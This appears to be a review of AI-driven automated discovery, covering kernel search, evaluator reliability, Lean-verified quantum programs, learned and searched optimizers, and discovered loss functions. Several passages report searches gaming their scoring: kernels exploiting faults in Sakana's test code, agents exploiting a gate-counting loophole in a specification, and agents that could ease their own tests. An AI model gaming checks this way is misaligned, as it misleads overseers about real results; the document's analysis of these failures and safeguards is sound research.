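In the JustGoal experiments, kernels written for a single input size averaged 1.18 times the speed of the reference kernels across 12 combinations of operation and size. When one run had to cover every size listed for an operation, the average fell to 0.71. A specialized system with extra tools and a set workflow averaged 0.97 on this broader task. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model struggles to group similar sizes and divide up the work. But each run had the same 24 hours, so the broader task also left less time per size. 杨 instead describes the weakness as difficulty with overall design rather than details.

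On a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, ForgeKernel's average speedup was 1.76 on public inputs and 1.85 on hidden ones, but its speedup on one sparse attention operation fell from 1.46 to 0.21. One of the leading kernels early in CompoundingKernel's search passed every official test but failed on other input sizes, where its rounding errors grew too large. Fixing the error set the search back, but it eventually found a kernel 2.65 times as fast as the faulty one. Qu and colleagues can't prove that any of their kernels are correct for all inputs, because the proof tools they examined don't model the B200's newest instructions.

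A kernel's speedup can disappear on a different chip. Wiedemann and colleagues re-timed kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier system from Sakana AI, on an older Nvidia GPU. The average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.42 to 1.005 for single operations but stayed at about 1.6 for fused operations. They also used KernelFoundry to optimize kernels for two Intel GPUs, then tested each GPU's kernels on the other. On each GPU, 70% of the kernels optimized for it were faster than their counterparts optimized for the other. There is less evidence for TPUs. Qu and colleagues compare seven other recent systems, only one of which has TPU results. A later section on production results covers Google's reports on AlphaEvolve's TPU kernels.

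How much a faster kernel speeds up a whole model depends on the kernel's original share of the running time. KernelFoundry made one operation in Meta's Llama 3.2 language model 7.9 times as fast, which cut the time for a full pass through the model by 8%, from 0.413 to 0.38 seconds. By Amdahl's law, the operation had taken about 9% of the original time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 9%.

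Nvidia's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* reports a wider range for Nvidia's own library kernels, which it doesn't present as AI-written. They run 1.3 to 2 times as fast as unfused versions and speed up training by 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 93% for GPT-OSS. A twofold speedup could produce a 93% gain only if the unfused versions had taken about 96% of the running time. Much of the GPT-OSS gain therefore probably comes from another change, which lets the GPU continue without waiting for the CPU.

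Qu and colleagues plan to test their kernels in software that serves language models to users. They expect smaller gains there, because such software already uses well-tuned libraries. 杨 reports that ForgeKernel's kernels are already in a training framework and have run in long-text training tests of the small language model MiniCPM5-1B, but doesn't say how much they sped up training.

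## What the search needs from its scoring program, and what happens when the program is wrong

CompoundingKernel concludes that the rate of reliable measurements limits its search. Other searches face the same limit. A search may score thousands or millions of candidates, so each score has to take little compute. It also keeps the highest-scoring candidates, including any that score well only because of a scoring error.

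The clearest successes avoid both problems. A computer can completely check one of AlphaTensor's multiplication methods or AlphaDev's sorting routines in a fraction of a second. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on the performance of computer systems suits automated discovery because its problems come with reliable ways to check a solution.

### Six kinds of evaluator

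The table lists evaluators roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Evaluator | What a good score establishes | Cost of one score | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The candidate meets its specification on every input | A mechanical check, once someone has written the proof | The specification describes the wrong problem |
| Exhaustive test | The answer is right on every possible input | Grows with the number of inputs | A fault in the test program |
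| Sampled test | The answer is right on the inputs tried | Often under a second | Rare inputs that the test misses |
| Timing | The speed on one machine with one set of inputs | Microseconds to hours | Noise, and different results on other machines |
| Small training run | The result at one model size | Minutes to days of chip time | The gain disappears in larger models |
| Human judgment | The opinion of the people asked | Minutes to weeks of their time | Inconsistent or mistaken judges |

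Random tests are more likely to let a wrong program through when a search uses them, because the search tests many programs. A program that gives wrong answers on 1 in 1,000 inputs passes n random tests with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 92% for 80 tests and 5% for 3,000. A 5% risk may be acceptable for a single program, but if a search produces 10,000 programs with faults like this, about 500 of them will pass all 3,000 tests.

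### Proofs for programs that no machine can run

A search can't test most useful quantum programs by running them, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs and today's quantum processors are too small. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI used proofs instead of test runs.

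For each problem, researchers wrote a specification in Lean, a proof-checking system. The specification defined the task, the permitted error and how to measure resource use, and left blanks for the program, its resource use and the proofs. Teams of agents based on Google's Gemini 4 models filled in the blanks. A separate program then confirmed that the agents had not changed the specification and that their proofs used only Lean's standard axioms. Solutions that passed and cut resource use by at least 5% went into a shared wiki, where other teams could build on them without checking them by hand.

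For four of the five problems, the quantity to minimize was the number of error-corrected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected machines.

| Calculation | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290× |
| Energy absorption in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
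| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× |

The fifth problem was to find marked items in a list while making several queries at once. The new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods. This result covers all sufficiently large lists, so no finite number of tests could establish it.

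The fusion program simulates the motion of 218 electrons and a fast particle in a series of steps, and the number of steps depends on a bound on the strength of the interactions. The earlier bound had to cover every state the qubits could represent, including physically impossible arrangements of electrons. The agents found a way to keep some of these arrangements from raising the bound. The new program takes 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. It also needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

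Most of the largest reduction, for the arcsine, came from testing rather than proof. The agents first considered only circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate, so they could test each one in seconds. This brought the cost down to 415,000, about 1/260 of the baseline. The researchers then lifted the restriction and relied on Lean proofs, which reduced the cost by another 11%. The arcsine baseline also dates from 2018, whereas the team updated the enzyme baseline with recent improvements. Without that update, the enzyme result would have looked like a fivefold reduction.

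All of these figures are estimates, since none of the programs has run on a quantum computer. The fusion program needs about 10¹¹ T gates per run, at least 100,000 times the roughly one million operations expected of early error-corrected machines. Earlier circuits from AlphaEvolve ran on Google's Willow processor with a tenth of the error of previous circuits, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The Argentine outlet Infobae points out that the November figures come from the company itself and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. Google published the specifications and solutions, so anyone can repeat the proof check, but that check doesn't show whether the baselines are fair.

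Even with a proof, people still have to check the specification. Some flawed candidates exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, a common three-qubit operation, which lowered the stated gate count without improving the circuit. Researchers and agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specifications. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Lean-QuantumAlg* and try to reduce how much people have to read. In their framework, people need to review less than 1% of the source code that each algorithm imports, once they have audited the shared parts.

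### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that writes GPU kernels, and claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Within days, users on X reran the published code and got very different results, and one reported a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, identified a subtle mistake in the code. He also said the team should have stopped to think when two benchmark runs gave wildly different results.

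Sakana acknowledged that kernels had benefited from faults in the test code. It apologized, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper. Intel's KernelFoundry team later measured average speedups far below tenfold, although the older GPU in that test may explain some of the difference.

A search is good at finding faults in its scoring program, even though it isn't designed to look for them. Suppose one kernel in 100,000 benefits from a fault and appears 100 times as fast as PyTorch, while the best kernel that doesn't is three times as fast. Someone who tests ten kernels will almost certainly not come across one that benefits, but a search that tries a million will probably find several, rank them first, and use them as parents for new kernels. One safeguard that takes little effort is to compare each kernel's time with the minimum the hardware allows, as Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench does.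 A time below that minimum points to an error in either the test or the estimated minimum.

Some benchmarks shared by several groups also have faulty evaluators. *AgentDiscover* reports that the original evaluator for a signal-processing task let programs score well without solving the task properly. The paper excludes that evaluator's scores and reports reruns of every competing system with a corrected version.

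### Cheap scores in place of expensive ones

Many evaluators are accurate but too slow for a search, so the search usually relies on a proxy, a faster score used in place of the slower one. AlphaTensor used the number of multiplications as a proxy for running time, and AlphaDev used the number of instructions. Neither proxy reliably identified the fastest program. Small training runs serve as proxies for large ones, but some gains found that way disappear at larger sizes.

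People usually choose the proxy before the search starts. In DuoDiscover, a framework that Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues published in October 2026, agents search for the target program and its proxy together. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, adapted it to hardware design at Google as DuoArchitect. A prefetcher is a part of a processor that guesses which data a program will need and loads it into the cache, the fast memory on the chip. Fully testing one prefetcher design in a simulator takes more than a day and about 3,000 hours of processor-core time.

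DuoArchitect tests designs in three stages:

1. Agents write their own quick tests, which take between a second and 34 minutes, and use them to discard weak designs.
2. Promising designs go to a fixed test on a computing cluster, which takes about two to four hours.
3. Each new best design gets the full test, but the agents never see the result.

In the main run, which lasted about 13 days, an estimated 19,800 designs went through the first stage, 1,521 through the second and 22 through the third. Giving all 19,800 the full test would have taken about 59 million core-hours, while all of the team's runs together used a little over 300,000.

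The quick tests replay recordings of real programs in the simulator. Using fewer and shorter recordings saves time but makes the ranking of designs less accurate. Kon and colleagues measured this accuracy by counting how often the quick test put two designs in the same order as the cluster test did, using only pairs whose cluster test scores differed by at least 0.1%.

| Recordings in the quick test | Speed relative to the cluster test | Pairs in the right order |
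|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3× | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| 16–20 | 26× | 55 of 71 (77%) |
| 7–15 | 65× | 142 of 250 (57%) |
| 6 or fewer | 59× | 67 of 135 (50%) |

With six recordings or fewer, the quick test did no better than chance. It also wasn't faster than the next larger size, because building and starting the simulator took up much of the time. The 56-recording figure comes from only 22 pairs, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

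Agents also altered their private copies of the simulator to find out what was slowing the processor down. One agent suspected that the tables the processor uses to find data in memory kept dropping out of the cache, so it simulated a processor in which they always stayed there. Keeping the tables in the second-level cache made programs 2.2% to 8.3% faster, while keeping them in the last-level cache made almost no difference. The agent then designed a real mechanism for the second-level cache.

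When the same agents write a design and its test, they can raise their scores by making the test easier. *DecoEvo* describes this risk for open-ended tasks, where a language model grades answers against a list of criteria and the search revises the criteria too. DuoArchitect limits the risk by using the agents' quick tests only to decide which designs to submit to the cluster test. Agents can't change the cluster test, which runs each submission on a clean copy of the simulator.

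The best prefetcher made simulated programs 9.2% faster than the baseline, compared with 3.5% for the winner of a recent design contest and 3.9% for an earlier AI system. It came from a search that scored designs on a processor with half the usual cache, yet it also did best with full-size caches. Kon and colleagues argue that a large cache hides the slowdown from loading useless data, so scores measured with one don't separate careful designs from wasteful ones. Their explanation is plausible, but they ran each version of the search only once, and the winning run also tested the most designs.

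### The best of many noisy scores

Random error is also a problem, even when the evaluator has no faults. Suppose 1,000 candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each is measured once with a normally distributed error of 1% (one standard deviation). The highest of the 1,000 scores lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 3.2% better than the baseline. The false gain is about 1.5% for the best of ten candidates and 3.9% for the best of 10,000.

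Usually some candidates really are better. Suppose their true speeds vary by 0.5%, again as one standard deviation, and the measurement error is still 1%. The measured speeds then vary by √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12%, and the best of 1,000 appears 3.6% better. On average, the real share of that lead is

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2,

so the winner is truly only about 0.7% better.

The remedy is to measure the winner again and report only the new result. In the first example, the new result would average zero. A search can also retest its finalists before choosing one. Measuring each of the top ten another 100 times would double the total number of measurements and reduce the error for each to 0.1%. Luck would then add only about 0.15% to the best of the ten, and a final round of new measurements would remove that too. Organizers of training speedruns ask for repeated runs for the same reason.

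New inputs are needed to check whether the search has adapted to the ones it was scored on, because repeating a measurement on the same inputs doesn't reveal this. On one programming-contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that two search systems both improved their public scores, but on hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610. DuoArchitect's prefetcher kept most of its gain on new inputs. On processors with half the usual cache, it gained 14.0% on the 14 four-program combinations used in the search and 12.0% on 469 new ones.

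Timing benchmarks can be unreliable even before a search begins. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues examined 740 tasks in which an AI system has to speed up existing software. They reran the official solutions on four types of cloud machine. Only 11 of 140 solutions in the SWE-Perf benchmark gave a valid speedup across the machines, compared with 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency.

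In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers comparing search systems often run too few trials to tell a better system from a lucky one. In their own tests, no system was reliably best across models and problems. Early progress did predict the final result, so a partial run could show which systems to stop. Starting several systems, stopping the weak ones and giving their computing time to the rest worked better than picking one system at random.

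### How far better evaluators can extend the method

One view is that the need for a good score confines automated discovery to narrow problems. A computer can time a sorting routine, but it can't easily measure whether a theory explains anything or whether engineers will be able to maintain a program in ten years. Even where a score exists, people may have to do much of the work. According to Infobae, Google's quantum researchers credit their results both to their knowledge of quantum algorithms and to the design of the agent teams.

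The quantum and prefetcher projects are the best evidence for the opposite view, because neither would have been feasible if every candidate had needed a full trial. The quantum project used proof to search among programs that no machine can run. The prefetcher project used proxies to make its search practical, since the full test takes more than a day.

However, both projects had a trusted final check, either Lean or the full simulator. They extend the method to the many problems where such a check is slow or hard to apply, but they don't show that it works where people disagree about what to measure. A language model can grade open-ended work, but a search can then raise the grade without improving the work.

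Formal proof also narrows the search, because agents can't improve anything that the specification holds fixed. Google's specification for the enzyme problem fixed the mathematical representation of the molecule's energy. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that this excluded the kind of change behind several recent advances by human researchers.

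## Training experiments with learned and discovered optimizers

A better optimizer could shorten every training run that uses it, but testing one requires training networks with it. Searches therefore score candidates on small training runs, and the best-scoring candidate may do worse on large ones.

Searches have produced two kinds of optimizer. A learned optimizer is itself a small neural network, which reads gradients and outputs a change for each weight. A discovered optimizer is a short formula that a search program found, and people can read it like one written by hand. The usual baseline for both is Adam, which people designed in 2014. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight:

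m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here g is the gradient, η is the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The full version also corrects both averages for starting at zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 10, m and √v both settle at 10, so the weight moves by η at each step. If the gradient stays at 0.001, the weight still moves by η. But if the gradient alternates between 10 and −10, m stays close to zero and the weight moves about a twentieth as far at each step. AdamW, a common version for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

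### Optimizers that are neural networks

Modern work on learned optimizers began in 2016, when Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM, a network with memory, as an optimizer. The LSTM processed each of a model's weights separately, so the same small network could train models of any size. They trained it by gradient-based meta-learning, in which an outer training loop adjusts the optimizer used in an inner loop.

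Because calculating the outer gradient often fails over long inner runs, later researchers estimated it by trial. They shift the optimizer's settings θ by a small random amount ε in both directions, train a model with each version, and compare the losses J:

outer gradient ≈ ε · (J(θ + ε) − J(θ − ε)) / (2σ²),

where σ is the typical size of the shifts. A single estimate is very noisy, so the method averages many of them, and each one requires two training runs.

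In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used this method on a very large scale. Their outer training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 chips for about four weeks and took roughly 4,000 TPU-months. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) put this at about ten times the computation used for GPT-3. The training problems were randomly generated and included image models, language models and other learned optimizers.

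For each weight matrix, VeLO runs an LSTM on summaries such as the average gradient, the current loss and the share of training completed. The LSTM sets the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the change for each individual weight. The user doesn't choose a step size but has to state the total number of training steps in advance.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes less than an hour to train on one chip. VeLO was faster on every task than Adam with a tuned step size. On about half, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss, and on 14%, more than 16 times as many. However, these tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on. Metz and colleagues also reported that VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters,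 it did worse than an untuned standard optimizer.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO independently on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings and disputed three claims:

- **No tuning needed.** The stated number of steps acts as a setting that needs tuning. When VeLO expected the full number, it reached the training target in time only on a task about molecules. When it expected 75% of that number, it did so only on a task about predicting ad clicks.
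- **Lower loss.** VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four tasks.
- **Faster training.** On a speed score where 1 means fastest on every task, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19.

VeLO did better on data held back from training, with a speed score of 0.71 compared with 0.49 for the best hand-designed optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suggest that it benefited from fitting the training data less closely, since several of the tasks are prone to overfitting.

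The two teams' results also conflict on the molecule task. It was the only one of six MLCommons tasks on which Metz and colleagues found VeLO worse than tuned Adam, but the one on which Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO had the lowest training loss. The ranking evidently depends on the settings and training budget, and four tasks are too few to show how good VeLO is in general. In a later test, *PyLO* (2025) found that VeLO matched or beat Adam on image models of three sizes over 150,000 steps.

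### Muon and the smaller learned optimizers

The newest learned optimizers use a step from Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024 and tested in public training speedruns. Adam handles each weight separately, whereas Muon handles a whole weight matrix at once. For example, the running average of the gradient might be a matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This matrix combines a strong pattern, in which all four weights change together, with a pattern a hundredth as strong, in which the diagonal weights go up and the other two go down. If the gradient stays the same, Adam moves all four weights equally, so the weak pattern is missing from its update. Muon uses a few matrix multiplications to give both patterns approximately the same strength, which produces a matrix close to one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

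Celo2 passes each weight's data through a small learned network and then applies Muon's step to the result. Outer training took 4.5 GPU-hours, on tiny networks that classify 8 × 8-pixel images. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, because earlier learned optimizers that also set the step size failed on large models. Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in outer training. Celo2 reached a lower loss than VeLO and AdamW, and was competitive with Muon. A version without Muon's step did worse on a smaller language model, so some of the gain comes from Muon's step, which people designed.

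*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a method for training learned optimizers. Normally, every training run starts with a fresh network, so the optimizer is trained on many early steps and few late ones. ELO instead starts 80% of runs from the best point of an earlier run. At first, it also trains the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon. For one simple learned optimizer, these changes raised the accuracy of an image model from 32% to 75%, slightly above the 74% reached with AdamW.

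ELO also improved Celo2, which then beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest training the optimizers on larger tasks, but haven't tried it.

### Lion, a formula found by search

Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found Lion by evolving short optimizer programs, as they describe in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Lion's update is

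c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η · (sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g,

where λ sets the weight decay. The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by exactly η, however large or small its gradient is. With β₁ = 0.9, m = 0.4 and g = −1, c is 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26, and the weight moves down. If g were −5 instead, c would be −0.14, and the weight would move up. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two, so it needs half as much memory for them.

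Chen and colleagues reported that Lion classified images more accurately than Adam and needed less training compute. The review *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) praises the formula as compact and easy to analyze, but warns that an optimizer found on small tasks may not suit full-scale language models. Lion did worse than AdamW in a later comparison, described below, on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. This is weak evidence against Lion, because it usually needs a smaller step size than AdamW and the paper reporting the comparison doesn't describe tuning each optimizer separately.

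In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) describes a similar search that combined basic operations on gradients and their running averages. Marfinetz also claims improvements over Adam on image benchmarks.

### Why optimizer comparisons mislead

Tuning can matter more than the choice of optimizer. In the first section's example, gradient descent on the loss (w − 3)² from w = 0, the loss after five steps is 0.97 with a step size of 0.1 but less than 0.000001 with a step size of 0.4. A researcher who tuned a new method but left the baseline at 0.1 would report an enormous gain, even if both methods were gradient descent.

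Speed-ups can also exaggerate small differences in loss, because the loss falls slowly late in training. If doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by only 1%, an optimizer that ends with a 1% lower loss counts as twice as fast.

Stopping runs early can also change how optimizers rank. Most training schedules reduce the step size toward the end, and the loss then drops. VeLO learned to do something similar, and its loss falls sharply just before the specified final step. Comparing it with another optimizer halfway through would therefore understate its final performance. Conversely, an optimizer that makes fast early progress may look better in a short test than in a full run.

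Results from small models are unreliable because an optimizer's lead can disappear at a larger size, as ELO's lead over Muon did. In *Fantastic pretraining optimizers and where to find them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer carefully and tested it at several model sizes. The speed-ups over AdamW claimed in earlier papers shrank once AdamW was well tuned, and shrank further as models grew.

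AlgoPerf, MLCommons' contest for training methods, makes comparisons fairer by fixing the tasks, hardware and amount of tuning, and measuring how long each method takes to reach a set quality. Hand-designed methods won both divisions of the first round in 2024. Distributed Shampoo, which handles whole matrices as Muon does, won the division that allowed tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the one that didn't.

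### Searches by language models in 2026

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has language models write optimizers in a small special-purpose language whose building blocks include running averages, signs, normalization and Muon's matrix step. A simplified Adam takes six lines in this language, and a simplified Muon takes four. One model role proposes ideas, another turns them into programs, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth reviews the results. The compiler rejects invalid programs before training starts.

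The search tested candidates on models with 50 million to 514 million parameters, and the best ones went on to a final test on a model with 1.1 billion. The winner, RS-MR, adds three changes to Muon. It evens out the rows of the matrix before Muon's step, limits very large updates, and reduces the update for blocks of weights where the gradient and its running average disagree. The table shows how well each trained model predicted new text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

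| Optimizer | Bits per byte | Optimizer memory |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.798 | 1,913 MB |
| Muon | 0.803 | 1,906 MB |
| AdamW | 0.898 | 3,812 MB |
| Lion | 0.920 | 1,906 MB |

RS-MR beat Muon by 0.57%. It was ahead at every check during the run, and nine related programs from the search also beat Muon, so the lead probably doesn't come only from picking a lucky program. But Li and colleagues describe no repeat runs and no separate tuning of Muon, and either could erase a lead this small. The final run was also short, at about three tokens per parameter, while a common recommendation is 20. It is unclear how much the four roles contributed, because the appendix labels the ten programs as discoveries of OpenEvolve, the general-purpose search system.

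*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) uses a coding agent that watches a training run and can rewrite the optimizer at 20 points during it, instead of searching for a single formula. Between runs, a second agent improves the first one's instructions, written advice and code library. Over five generations, this produced 21 versions, which were scored on three small tasks.

One of these tasks was training a language model with 34 million parameters. AdamW reached a loss of 4.480, or 4.478 with a tuned step size. An agent's optimizer reached 4.332 without the accumulated advice and 4.307 with it, so most of the improvement over AdamW came from using an agent, even without the advice. Much of the improvement may also come from Muon. Across all tasks and models, 79% of the final optimizers from agents with the advice used Muon or a similar step, compared with 35% from agents without it. Lu and colleagues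 didn't include plain Muon as a baseline, so their results don't show whether the agents' optimizers were better than Muon alone.

The advice carried over unevenly to six new tasks. It improved the results of Claude Opus 5.5, the model used during the search, on four tasks but slightly lowered its average score. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 each improved on five. On the new image and text tasks, Opus 5.5 did best with advice from the first generation. Later advice was more specific to the three original tasks. The evolved code also worked poorly without an agent to adapt it. On one image task, it reached 35% accuracy, compared with 56% for the original AdamW settings.

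*CliffSearch* (2026) started from Muon, Adam and AdamW, and one of its searches also refined Muon. So far, these searches have mostly improved or reused Muon, which humans designed in 2024.

### Which optimizers train large models

Developers quickly adopted Muon and have used it to train large models released in 2025 and 2026. Moonshot AI, for example, used a modified version to train Kimi K2.

Lion is the clearest case of a machine-found optimizer in real use. MosaicML used it to train MPT-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model released in 2023, and Chen and colleagues say that Google uses it to train a model that predicts clicks on search ads. Developers often don't publish their training methods, so it is unclear whether any of the leading language models of 2026 used Lion or another machine-found optimizer.

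Learned optimizers have had less success. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the optimizers' limited adoption to the amount of compute outer training requires and to poor results on unfamiliar tasks. Celo2 has largely solved the first problem, but its developers still describe training large general-purpose models with it as a hope for the future.

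## Training experiments with discovered loss functions and reinforcement-learning rules

An optimizer uses the gradients of a loss function to change a network's weights, so a better loss function could also improve training. The standard loss function for classifying images is cross-entropy, −log y, where y is the probability that the network assigns to the right class. A formula this short suits automated search because a program can easily generate thousands of alternatives.

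A search for loss functions has to test each candidate by training a network with it, because neither the function's formula nor the value it reaches shows how useful it is. For example, a function that always returns 0 gives every network a perfect loss but can't be used to train one. The search therefore needs an inner and an outer loop, like the search for learned optimizers. The inner loop trains a new network with each candidate loss, and the outer loop uses the networks' accuracy on held-out examples to choose the next candidates.

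Accuracy wouldn't work as the loss itself. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves every classification unchanged, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

### Losses for image classification

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, used genetic programming to evolve loss functions from logarithms, squares, square roots and basic arithmetic. They scored each candidate by the accuracy of a small network after 2,000 training steps on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One run produced the Baikal loss, whose graph resembles the floor of Lake Baikal:

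L = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ/yᵢ − log yᵢ), summed over the n classes,

where yᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and xᵢ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

With two classes and probability y for the right one, the Baikal loss is half of 1/y − log y − log(1 − y). That expression equals 3.39 at y = 0.5, 2.99 at 0.71, 3.52 at 0.9 and 5.63 at 0.99, so the loss rises again as y approaches 1, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling. Baikal's minimum is at y = 1/√2 for two classes and 1/√n for n classes. For ten digits, that is a probability of about 0.32 for the right digit and 0.076 for each of the others. The right digit still has the highest probability, but the loss penalizes raising it further. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen think this reduces overfitting. Baikal's lead over cross-entropy grew when they used less training data, which fits their explanation.

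Ten networks trained with cross-entropy averaged 98.99% test accuracy, while ten trained with Baikal averaged 99.33%. A second search tuned the formula's coefficients and reached 99.47%, nearly halving the error rate of cross-entropy. Baikal also transferred to CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, where it beat cross-entropy at every training length tested, with the largest lead in short runs.

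Some of the faster training may be due to the step size rather than the form of the loss function. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the step size by that constant. The tuned formula includes an overall factor of 2.73, so the second search could in effect tune the step size, while cross-entropy kept a fixed step size of 0.01.

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write loss functions for CIFAR-10. Their system trained an image network with each one for five passes through the data, then showed GPT-4 the accuracy. GPT-4 first proposed label smoothing, a known technique that sets the target for the right class slightly below 100%. It then tried a version of squared error, and combining the two brought another large improvement. The three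 best losses also worked with other network designs and in runs of 100 passes.

Label smoothing, like Baikal, discourages certainty. *Next Generation Loss Function for Image Classification* (2024) presents a loss from another genetic programming search that also has a built-in effect against overfitting. These searches found new formulas, but people already knew that it helps to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident.

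### DiscoPOP, a loss for learning from preferences

Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. An earlier method first trained a separate network to predict these judgments, then used reinforcement learning to make the chat model score well on them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which people designed in 2023, uses the pairs directly. For each pair it computes

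ρ = log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r)),

where c is the chosen answer, r is the rejected one, p is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the model as it was at the start. The loss is log(1 + exp(−βρ)), with β a setting chosen by the user. At the start, ρ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the model becomes twice as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, ρ is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.05, the loss falls to 0.659.

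Replacing log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = βρ, with another function of z gives a different training method. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for such functions, showing it earlier ones with their scores. For each valid proposal, they fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters and scored it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in short conversations. After about 100 proposals, they singled out one they named DiscoPOP:

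f(z) = (1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−z)) + s · exp(−z), with s = 1/(1 + exp(−z/0.05)).

The weight s rises from near 0 to near 1 as z increases, so the formula is close to DPO's logistic loss when the model favors the rejected answer and close to an exponential loss when the model favors the chosen one.

The switch creates a hill in the loss. f rises from 0.786 at z = −0.12 to 0.878 at z = 0.07, then falls as the model learns the preference. Training starts at z = 0, where the loss is still rising, so gradient descent on a single pair would make the rejected answer more likely. The model in the DPO example, with z = 0.069, would be almost exactly at the top. Lu and colleagues suggest that this non-convex region might help by adding randomness or by changing which pairs the model learns from first, but they haven't shown that it does.

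The hill may also explain why DiscoPOP with β = 0.01 got stuck writing mostly negative movie reviews in a test that called for positive ones. The search always used β = 0.05, which puts the top of the hill at ρ = 1.4. With β = 0.01, the top moves to ρ = 7.2, so the model's preference has to shift much further before the loss pushes it in the right direction. With β at 2.5 or more, training broke down entirely.

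The table shows DiscoPOP, two versions of DPO, and two other losses from the search. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4, acting as judge, picks a model's answer over one from GPT-4. The adjusted rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The summary test compares the model's summaries of forum posts with ones that people preferred.

| Loss | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval wins | Adjusted for length | Summary wins |
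|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 11.2% | 12.8% | 88.3% |
| DPO, official Hugging Face model | 7.810 | 12.0% | 14.7% | not listed |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 14.9% | 88.5% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% | 14.8% | 87.6% |

DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score in the search but did worse than DPO on the other two tests. DiscoPOP ranked sixth among the seven new losses that Lu and colleagues list. They chose it partly because it did well on the other tests, so those tests are not a fully independent check. Its lead over DPO is also hard to distinguish from chance. The two DPO models use the same loss function, yet their length-adjusted scores differ by 1.9 points. DiscoPOP leads the weaker one by about the same amount and the official one by less than 0.1 points.

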